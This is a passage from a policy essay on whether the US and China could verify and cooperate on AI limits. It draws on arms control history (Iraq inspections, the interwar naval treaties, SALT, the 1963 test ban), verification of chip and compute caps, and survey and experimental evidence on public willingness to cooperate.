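Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension without intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for keeping him alive, and he lived in palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters.

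Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this sort. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had fallen to a level tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Britain had also promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that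 inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth.

Cold War arms talks differed in what checking compliance required. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972 after satellites had made it easier to count missiles. For smaller missiles on mobile launchers, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The two sides eventually settled for more limited checks, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without disclosing the design of permitted ones.

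These three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are not minor examples. But because the authors chose which cases to study, the cases show only that fear of disclosure has wrecked some deals and don't establish that it wrecks most.

### Why AI models are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tried to avoid this problem by examining every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or a platform for weapons, 24 in all. They sorted the technologies by *distinguishability*, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and *integration*, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals more that has nothing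 to do with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

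Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Five is a small sample, and they sorted the technologies themselves.

Technologies can move between these categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more for the 1972 agreement than better satellites did, so Vaynman has co-written two different explanations of that agreement's success. Peaceful and military spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage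 it. Several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed partly for that reason.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. An inspector would need access to the inner workings of a system to learn its purpose, and the same algorithms might run in other weapons and commercial products. A general-purpose model makes the problem worse because it may have no separate military version to find.

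Their suggested solution is to limit what states do with AI rather than what they possess, since others can observe the effects of an action. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals' computers could be checked this way, but only after an attack, and somebody would still have to identify the attacker. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions also concerns behaviour, but observing effects would do little to verify it, because an outsider looking at a destroyed target can't tell whether an officer weighed the machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

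### Could inspectors count chips instead?

Vaynman and Volpe do not study components such as microprocessors, so applying their scheme to AI chips means extending it. Chips also score badly on both properties, but they are physical objects, and the largest AI developers gather them in huge buildings that use a lot of electricity. This makes a big data centre, like a battleship, harder to hide than software.

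A limit on computing power also avoids the need to tell military from civilian uses, because it can apply to both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. This would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but they would have had to do without lorries and cars. A low cap on AI computing would also sacrifice civilian benefits. A cap that affected only the few largest training runs would harm the civilian economy less, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

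*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes several ways to verify claims about AI. Inspectors might check how much computing power a developer used for a training run, or whether it trained a model on the data it claims. Both checks test a statement the developer has already made, so inspectors need not discover anything else. The Open Skies Treaty applied this principle by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent would be a device that reported only a data centre's total computing.

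Methods for verifying how computing power is used were at an early stage when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Verification devices would have to resist tampering by their hosts, and designing them might require detailed knowledge of each country's chips. Inspectors inside a data centre could also learn about its security systems. If two rivals developed the equipment together, either might build in a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

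### Helping a rival control its weapons

Governments sometimes want their enemies to have safer technology. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

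Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, asked in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why such help was possible in some cases and not in others. He argued that it depended on the know-how involved. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. More advanced safety technology depends on skills that engineers learn through practice and can't fully write down, so they have to teach one another in person. A long conversation about how to fit a lock can easily move on to the warhead itself, so the engineers need to know each other well enough to judge what they can safely discuss.

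RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing, and RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. It recommends that American and Chinese specialists start meeting before their governments need them to cooperate.

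That contact is now harder to maintain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint centre for this work outside Beijing ten years ago, and in July 2026 it hosted an unofficial meeting of experts.

Another argument against helping at all is that safety assistance may encourage the recipient to take more risks. RAND reports that American policymakers worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over them, which could have increased the overall danger. It is unclear how much this worry mattered, since in Ding's account American officials thought the benefits of helping Pakistan outweighed the drawbacks.

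The worry is reasonable for AI. An army that won't use an unreliable model might use a slightly more reliable one, which could then fail in a crisis. Many safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human ratings of its answers helps it follow instructions, but can also teach it to follow a ruling party's ideology. A test of whether a model can break into computers can help somebody train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are particularly valuable to companies short of chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

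### Which safety work gives away least

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of working with a rival in four areas of technical safety. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. *Infrastructure* includes shared software and computing facilities, and *evaluations* are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
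|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification research | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

The authors rated each area by reasoning about it, not by counting actual leaks, and they do not claim that the ranking is definitive. They also left out the benefits. Protocols are safe largely because they contain what everyone already knows, which may limit how much good they do.

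In the table, "verification research" means jointly developing methods of checking compliance, which is much less risky than letting a rival use them in one's own data centres. The risk of evaluations depends heavily on the subject. Testing whether a model produces biased text reveals little, while testing whether it can help build a biological weapon may require secret knowledge of such weapons. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected could be limited to protocols, with each country explaining when and how often it tests but keeping its most sensitive tests to itself.

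### Agreements that reveal little should come first

If disclosure is the main obstacle, rivals should begin with dialogue and declarations, then agree on common definitions and procedures, and then on how to test for less sensitive dangers. Verified limits would come last, if at all.

The incident channel is harder to classify because setting it up reveals almost nothing, but using it might reveal a lot. A government that reports an escaped model admits that it lost control and may have to describe what the model can do. So rivals would probably agree to a channel readily and then hesitate to send the first warning.

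Coe and Vaynman's theory also predicts which side will ask for more inspection. The United States favoured inspections in the Cold War partly because Soviet spies could already learn a great deal about its open society, while Americans could learn much less about the closed Soviet one. By the same reasoning, Washington would press for inspections of AI facilities and Beijing would prefer declarations. But American AI companies also keep many secrets, so the difference between the two sides may be smaller than it was with missiles.

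In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible in two ways. States that had relied on informal understandings protect themselves with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected to be deceived may take a chance on one with intensive verification. Rivals with a long history of suspicion could therefore go from almost nothing to close inspection without passing through the stages in between.

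### How rivalry makes disclosure more expensive

Governments that mistrust each other would sign the least revealing agreements first, because breaking an agreement that reveals little usually does little harm. Signing in that order therefore doesn't prove that disclosure is the obstacle.

The two explanations also overlap because the danger of revealing information depends on who receives it. Saddam could not safely open his palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The same floor plans would have been harmless if a friendly government had held them. Inspection removes the need to trust the inspected state, but that state must still be confident that the inspectors' government won't use the findings against it.

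Chip controls create this problem directly. To check a cap on computing power, American inspectors would need to know where China's large data centres are and which chips they contain. American officials could use that information to find out which companies had evaded the controls and what to restrict next. A Chinese company that depends on such chips has a reason to hide them even if it does not intend to break an AI agreement. In the model, containment therefore lowers the maximum level of inspection.

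Containment may also lower the floor, the detection rate a deal needs. In the example, the fast technology needed 63% detection when the ceiling was 50%. Suppose that containment makes life without a deal worse for the contained state by 5, and that either an agreement or a successful breach would end the pressure. S rises to 15 and G to 45, and the necessary detection falls to about 42%, because the contained state now has more to lose if it gets caught. A deal is then possible if the ceiling stays at 50%, but not if containment also lowers the ceiling to 40%. As with the trust threshold, the result depends on whether the contained state believes that an agreement would bring relief.

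To separate mistrust from fear of disclosure, researchers would need cases in which only one of them changed. If relations stayed bad but a new method of checking led to an agreement, fear of disclosure was probably the obstacle. If relations improved and the same inspections became acceptable, the change in intentions, or in beliefs about them, probably mattered more. In real cases, the two are seldom this easy to separate. The missile agreement with the factory sensor came after inspection methods had improved, but also after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence.

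The details of a refusal can also help show the reason for it. Iraq mostly obstructed inspectors at the sites where they could learn most about how Saddam was protected, which fits a fear of disclosure better than a general refusal to be bound. A government that rejected even an automatic device able to report only "within the limit" or "over the limit" could less plausibly say that it feared disclosure. Its refusal of a neutral inspection body would be weaker evidence of its motives, because the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives any state good reason to doubt that such bodies stay neutral. For AI, the most informative offer would be a limit that both governments say they want, with a check that both countries' engineers agree reveals only whether the limit is being met.

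## What do experiments and surveys show about willingness to cooperate with a rival?

Experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which the historical record rarely allows. They give some people a friendly message or an alarming news story, give others nothing, and compare what the two groups do. But the participants are nearly always students or ordinary citizens, who risk little by being wrong. Surveys can cover whole populations, but they record opinions without showing what caused them.

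### Announced concessions

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction) in 1962 as an alternative to both war and surrender. A government that follows GRIT begins by saying publicly that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a small, verifiable concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise, and invites the rival to respond. If the rival reciprocates, the government offers a larger concession. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates only to the same degree, then tries again. It keeps the means to defend itself throughout the process. The usual historical example is the exchange of concessions between Washington and Moscow in 1963.

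If Washington applied GRIT to chip controls, it might announce that it would license one kind of chip for Chinese hospitals from 1 March. It would also invite Beijing to take some step on AI safety, and would grant the first licences even if Beijing had not answered.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds against an apparently human opponent whose strategy the experimenters had fixed in advance. Some faced a GRIT player, who stated a general intention, announced specific choices and retaliated to some extent against exploitation. Others faced a competitive player who used announcements to deceive, a player who cooperated half the time, or a tit-for-tat player, who copied the other side's last move. The tit-for-tat player is the most useful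 comparison because it also rewarded cooperation and punished exploitation, but without explaining its moves.

GRIT did well in games of this kind. In one version with 96 players, players who moved second could exploit a cooperative opponent without risk, but they still cooperated more if the opponent had used GRIT. In another version with 120 players, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no further benefit.

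The wording of the announcement matters too, as Lindskold and Finch (1981) found in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*. Their 48 players faced a simulated partner who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some players received a handwritten note saying that the partner would cooperate because that was how both could earn the most points. Others got a note promising cooperation only if the player cooperated too, and the rest got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated and so was easiest to exploit.

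Governments usually prefer conditional offers. Under linkage, for example, Washington would ease chip controls only if Beijing accepted some AI commitment. Lindskold's experiment suggests that an unconditional first step might get a better response, but the laboratory conditions were very different from dealing with Beijing. The players were competing for points, the partner kept its word in all of the last ten rounds, and only about 16 people received each note. Yoder and Haynes's players, who knew that the other player might well be hostile, were much slower to cooperate.

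A player who plans to cheat can also write a note as easily as one who plans to cooperate, so by Kydd's reasoning the note should not have reassured anybody. It worked anyway, which suggests that the players gave a stranger the benefit of the doubt. A government that perceives containment is unlikely to do that. The same objection applies to Osgood's small first steps.

### Imagining the rival's view

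*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports matching survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics. Imagining the rival's view changed which policies people supported, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation. The opposite would be expected if the security dilemma arises because each side fails to see how threatening it looks. The experiments also found thinking consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents.

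One explanation is that the effect depends on what a person already believes about the rival. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fears and look for ways to calm them, while someone who thinks it is hostile will imagine its plans and want to prepare for them. This fits Jervis's view that people tend to interpret new information in line with their existing beliefs. If this is right, telling Americans how chip controls look from Beijing could harden some Americans' attitudes toward China.

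Abbe (2026) gives a similar warning in a monograph on how American security officials understand China. She argues that US observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto the Chinese, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. She thinks officials still need perspective-taking to anticipate Chinese decisions, but that it can amplify a conflict and should be combined with other measures.

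*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment on treaties. Researchers asked whether the United States should accept treaty requirements to cut carbon emissions or to stop making tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. Some of the 6,292 respondents were first asked to imagine themselves in the position of China or India, and doing so modestly increased support. The whole effect came from people with weak party loyalties, regardless of the country or issue. The researchers' summary describes a large shift among independents and moderate Republicans and little change among many others.

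The two experiments differ in several ways, so it's hard to know why one softened opinion and the other often hardened it. My best guess is that the difference in subject explains it, and a comparison that varied only the subject would settle the question.

People tend to look for a shared interest when they consider a treaty on emissions, and for a threat when they consider a rival's military activity. AI agreements could prompt either reaction. A channel for rivals to warn each other about escaped models looks more like climate cooperation, while a cap on computing power looks more like arms control between enemies.

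Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other remedies in parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, how much the two economies depend on each other, the existence of nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. Theorists have suggested that all four should ease the security dilemma, but none of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

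This finding weakens the hope that better explanations will calm either public, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of better policies. Reading that some weapons are purely defensive affects people much less than watching a rival replace its bombers with bunkers, and a government with inspectors and satellites would have more evidence than a survey respondent.

People who don't fear an attack may also dislike an agreement because they think the rival will gain more from it. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) uses parallel surveys in China and the United States to study how the changing balance of power affects public support for economic cooperation. It attributes the tension over trade to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. People could object to an AI agreement for the same reason if it slowed the leading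 country more than the one behind.

### Warnings about an AI arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an early experiment on this subject, before the October 2022 chip controls. They told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
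- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for people to use AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation.

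Only the Musk article changed opinion. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, though they do not explain what the percentage measures. They report no matching rise in support for cooperation. Hawking's article warned of the same kind of war but had no clear effect, which suggests that the wording or the messenger mattered as well as the danger.

*Appendix C* to the same report gives the sample as 2,000 people, or roughly 500 for each article and for the group that read none. With three articles and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect, so a single effect deserves some caution. The experiment also can't show how talk of rivalry affects opinion, because even the people who read no article had heard about the arms race.

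*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment on what people expect to happen. The 42 participants came from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give it control of military systems, and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation in the next 100 years.

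| Event | Without the crisis story | With the crisis story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The combined test for all four answers gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that if the story had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. With so few people, that is weak support, and it does not apply to the rise from 39% to 48% alone. These figures also measure expectations rather than willingness, since a person could think a near-disaster would force both governments into an agreement and still not want to sign one today. About eight of the people who read the story (38%) authorised the strike.

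### Chinese views of cooperation

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates become influential. Of these students, 60.7% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26% agreed.

People who think cooperation is necessary can still oppose a particular limit. When Corvino and Li asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 43% of the students opposed it and 35% supported it. Most were optimistic about AI, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. The students may also have been guarded in their answers. They gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their support for cooperation matched the government's position.

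American opinion also seems contradictory. Corvino and Li cite two 2023 polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In one, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In the other, 71% of American adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. If the two polls represent roughly the same public, at least three in ten Americans hold both views. They see no conflict between restricting China's technology and making an agreement with it, which is close to the claim that the two issues are independent.

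In *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and only 15% agreed that it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. Respondents still saw room for cooperation, most of all in trade, and 47% were optimistic about US–China relations over the next five years.

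Respondents worried more about the rivalry than about uncontrolled AI. About 60% called strategic competition with the United States a high or very high threat to China, 44% said the same of a technological blockade, and 30% said so of uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. If China agreed to accept chip limits for the sake of AI safety, many people would therefore have to tolerate what they consider the greater danger to reduce the smaller one.

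These figures show that perceived containment and interest in cooperation exist in the same population, but not how one affects the other. Researchers could test this by telling Chinese respondents, at random, either that Washington designed the chip controls to hold China down or that it designed them to keep chips from China's army, and then asking both groups about a specific agreement, such as inspections of data centres. Asking also about a less demanding agreement, such as an incident channel, would show whether perceived containment affects only the more demanding kinds.

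The Center for International Security and Strategy ran a somewhat similar test with news about trade. People who read nothing rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 for those who read negative reports, 48 for positive reports and 50 for neutral ones. Full support for trade countermeasures was 56% among people who read nothing and still 49% among those who read positive reports. If the groups were otherwise alike, the news caused these differences, so opinion of the United States can change.

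A real event, the announcement of a tentative trade deal between China and the United States, had a similar effect. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, report a telephone survey of 1,002 Chinese adults that two American organisations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, commissioned in 2025. Overall, 61% wanted China to mix friendly cooperation with limiting American power, 23% preferred mainly cooperation and 15% mainly limits. The governments announced the deal on 12 May, about a third of the way through the fieldwork. Support for a policy of friendly cooperation was 18% before the announcement and 28% after it.

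This fits the idea that relief from pressure makes people more willing to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because the people who answered in April and early May may have differed from those who answered later, and other news may have influenced their answers. It also doesn't show that pressure is useless, since a supporter of pressure could argue that the tariffs produced the deal.

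Kafura and colleagues also found that 32% of Chinese respondents who thought the United States had the stronger economy favoured friendly cooperation. Those who thought China's economy was stronger were more likely than average to want to limit American power. If beliefs about strength cause these preferences, controls that visibly kept the United States ahead might make the Chinese public more conciliatory. But people who like the United States may be more inclined to think it is strong.

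### Support for retaliation

Chinese support for cooperation coexists with support for retaliation. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026 as part of a Carter Center and Emory University project. Of those surveyed, 62% wanted their government to retaliate if the United States started a trade war, even if this harmed China's own economy.

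They also asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports.

| Preferred response to chip restrictions | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths | 40% |
| Invest more in China's semiconductor industry | 35% |
| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate directly with the United States | 4% |

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and China dominates their supply. Only 4% of respondents chose negotiation, which seems to count strongly against the claim that pressure induces agreement, at least among the public. Because the shares add up to 100%, the 4% includes only people who preferred negotiation to every other option on the list. Many of the others may accept it as a second step.

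There is some evidence that people would cooperate with a rival. Only 5% of Zeller and colleagues' respondents expected China to make great concessions in the trade dispute, but 57% expected a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides. In the Tsinghua survey, between 68% and 72% of people in each group gave leverage in negotiations as a reason to support countermeasures, though even more mentioned national dignity. For these people, retaliation is partly a way to bargain. With such public support, the Chinese government could use linkage, answering chip controls with rare earth limits and then offering to lift the limits if the chip controls were lifted too.

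The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a companion to the retaliation survey, describes a Chinese public that sees the United States as a threat but thinks China could still cooperate with it. This summarises most of the Chinese polling reasonably well, but the questions were mainly about trade. Support for "friendly cooperation" or for retaliation doesn't show whether people would accept foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre.

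### Do officials think like the public?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. They often object that officials have too much experience to reason like students or survey respondents. But where attitudes did differ, it was often because elites have a different mix of backgrounds rather than special expertise.

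Experiments on the public therefore give a fair first guess about officials. Officials work in groups, but groups don't seem to correct the errors that matter here. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) report that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more warlike, including reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. More diverse groups were no less prone to these biases.

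First impressions may also be harder to change in a group. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. Resolve, the determination to stand firm, is different from good faith. But if groups judge good faith in the same way, a single American concession would do little to persuade a committee in Beijing that had already decided the chip controls were containment.

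Officials can misread their own public too. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The surveys covered foreign policy in general, but an administration that made the same mistake about AI might avoid an agreement with China that voters would have accepted.

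Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still want to avoid looking weak. An experiment in China during the trade war found that the government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by describing the outcome as a win. The United States could undo this benefit by claiming the win for itself, even if it had been the one to back down. The two governments' different accounts of the Shenzhen understanding may therefore have helped each defend the understanding at home, while making it less clear what they had agreed.

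## What have hostile states agreed on in the past?

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades, and for nearly all of that time the United States and its allies embargoed technology that might strengthen the Soviet Union. The two governments still agreed on a crisis hotline, a ban on most kinds of nuclear test, limits on missiles, and rules for warships that met at sea. Containment therefore doesn't rule out agreement. It is harder to tell whether it delayed these agreements, helped bring them about or had no effect on them.

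### The embargo behind the agreements

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the embargo from January 1950. The US National Academies trace American policy to Congress's conclusion that trade before the Second World War had helped future enemies to arm. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* presents today's export limits on AI chips as a continuation of the same strategy of "technological containment".

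CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a secretive body in Paris whose members probably never put their basic understanding in writing. They kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A company could sell a banned item only if every member government approved an exception.

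The embargo was tighter in some years than others. By one estimate, the list of banned industrial goods had 285 items in January 1952 (during the Korean War), 118 in July 1958, 161 in 1965 and 151 in 1972. These counts are rough because CoCom never published its list, and some items could matter far more than others. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $124 million in 1972. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy it kept until 1989.

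| Year | Event | State of the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline and test ban agreed | in force |
| 1972 | Missile limits and naval rules agreed | in force, with more exceptions |
| 1980 | President Carter asks the Senate to set aside the SALT II missile treaty | tightened the same week |
| 1983 | Soviet delegation walks out of missile talks | tight |
| 1984 | Hotline upgrade agreed | tight |
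| 1987 | INF missile treaty signed | tight |

Rival states reached most of the agreements in this table under containment, so containment doesn't always deter agreement. The table also gives little support to the claim that pressure induces agreement, because none of these agreements lifted the embargo, which outlasted the Soviet Union. The table best supports the claim that containment and agreement are independent. But the embargo was in force from 1950, so it can't explain why the hotline came in 1963 and not in 1956.

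### From the speech to the treaty

The best-known case of two hostile states easing tension step by step is the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963. In October 1962, they had come close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before the Soviet Union removed them.

In his *American University Commencement* speech on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In response to Soviet claims that America was planning a war, he quoted the line about the wicked fleeing when nobody pursues them. Acheson had used the same line in 1949 to dismiss Soviet fears, but Kennedy went on to warn Americans not to form an equally distorted view of the other side.

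The Soviet government stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear Kennedy's speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full, as Bunn (2023) recounts in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*. Kennedy's aides had informally consulted Soviet officials beforehand, so the warm reception was not entirely spontaneous. Five days after the speech, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to the *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon.

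On 20 June the two governments signed the hotline agreement in Geneva. By 25 July American, Soviet and British negotiators had finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force in October. Over the following months, each superpower announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear material for weapons, as well as modest troop withdrawals from the front line in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the superpowers neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them. Khrushchev called this a "policy of reciprocal example".

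### Experiment or aftermath?

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment". He argued that one side showed restraint, the other returned it, and tension fell, much as Osgood had predicted with GRIT. He thought the process stalled that autumn because it had worked too well. The Clinton St. Quarterly quotes his reasons: the administration feared that public hopes were too high, West Germany objected bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun offering its own initiatives, so Washington had to keep matching them or spoil the mood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) objects that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson, so the process may have lasted longer than he thought.

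It is doubtful that Kennedy was running an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

The rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis had already changed both governments' view of the danger. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public opinion alone probably would not have produced the test ban, and gives more weight to the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to cut the cost of the arms race. China may also have mattered. Soviet talks with the Chinese Communist Party were breaking down in Moscow in the same month that the test ban talks succeeded there, which gave Khrushchev another reason to want calm in the West.

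The dates support the rival explanation, at least for the two formal agreements. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains that in 1962, before the missile crisis, both sides had proposed better communication between leaders, but only as part of plans for general disarmament that had no chance of success. In December 1962, two months after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately from disarmament. Work towards the hotline was therefore well advanced before Kennedy spoke. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had also already agreed to hold the Moscow talks that he announced.

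Kennedy gave up little with his other announcement. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so he was only promising not to resume tests, and only for as long as other countries held off too. Khrushchev probably gave up little with his bombers either, because the Soviet Union was putting its money into missiles. By Kydd's standard, these were weak signals, because a hostile state could have sent them too.

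The speech may still have sped up the treaty, because two frightened governments can both want a treaty and spend years waiting for the other to move. Etzioni's account also fits the later, unnegotiated cuts better than it fits the treaty. I think the crisis gave both governments a reason to agree, and the gestures helped them do so sooner. If so, GRIT helps governments act on willingness before it fades, more than it creates it.

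The treaty also exempted underground tests, and both countries continued testing underground. These tests are harder to detect from abroad and to tell apart from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on inspections. According to a history from the Hoover Institution, Moscow had resisted the exemption, partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. It eventually accepted the exemption, so a state that believes it is behind will sometimes sign a treaty that still allows activities in which its rival has the advantage.

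### Trade and missiles in 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms agreements, known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. A treaty limited each country's defences against missiles, and a second agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both sides kept adding them. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

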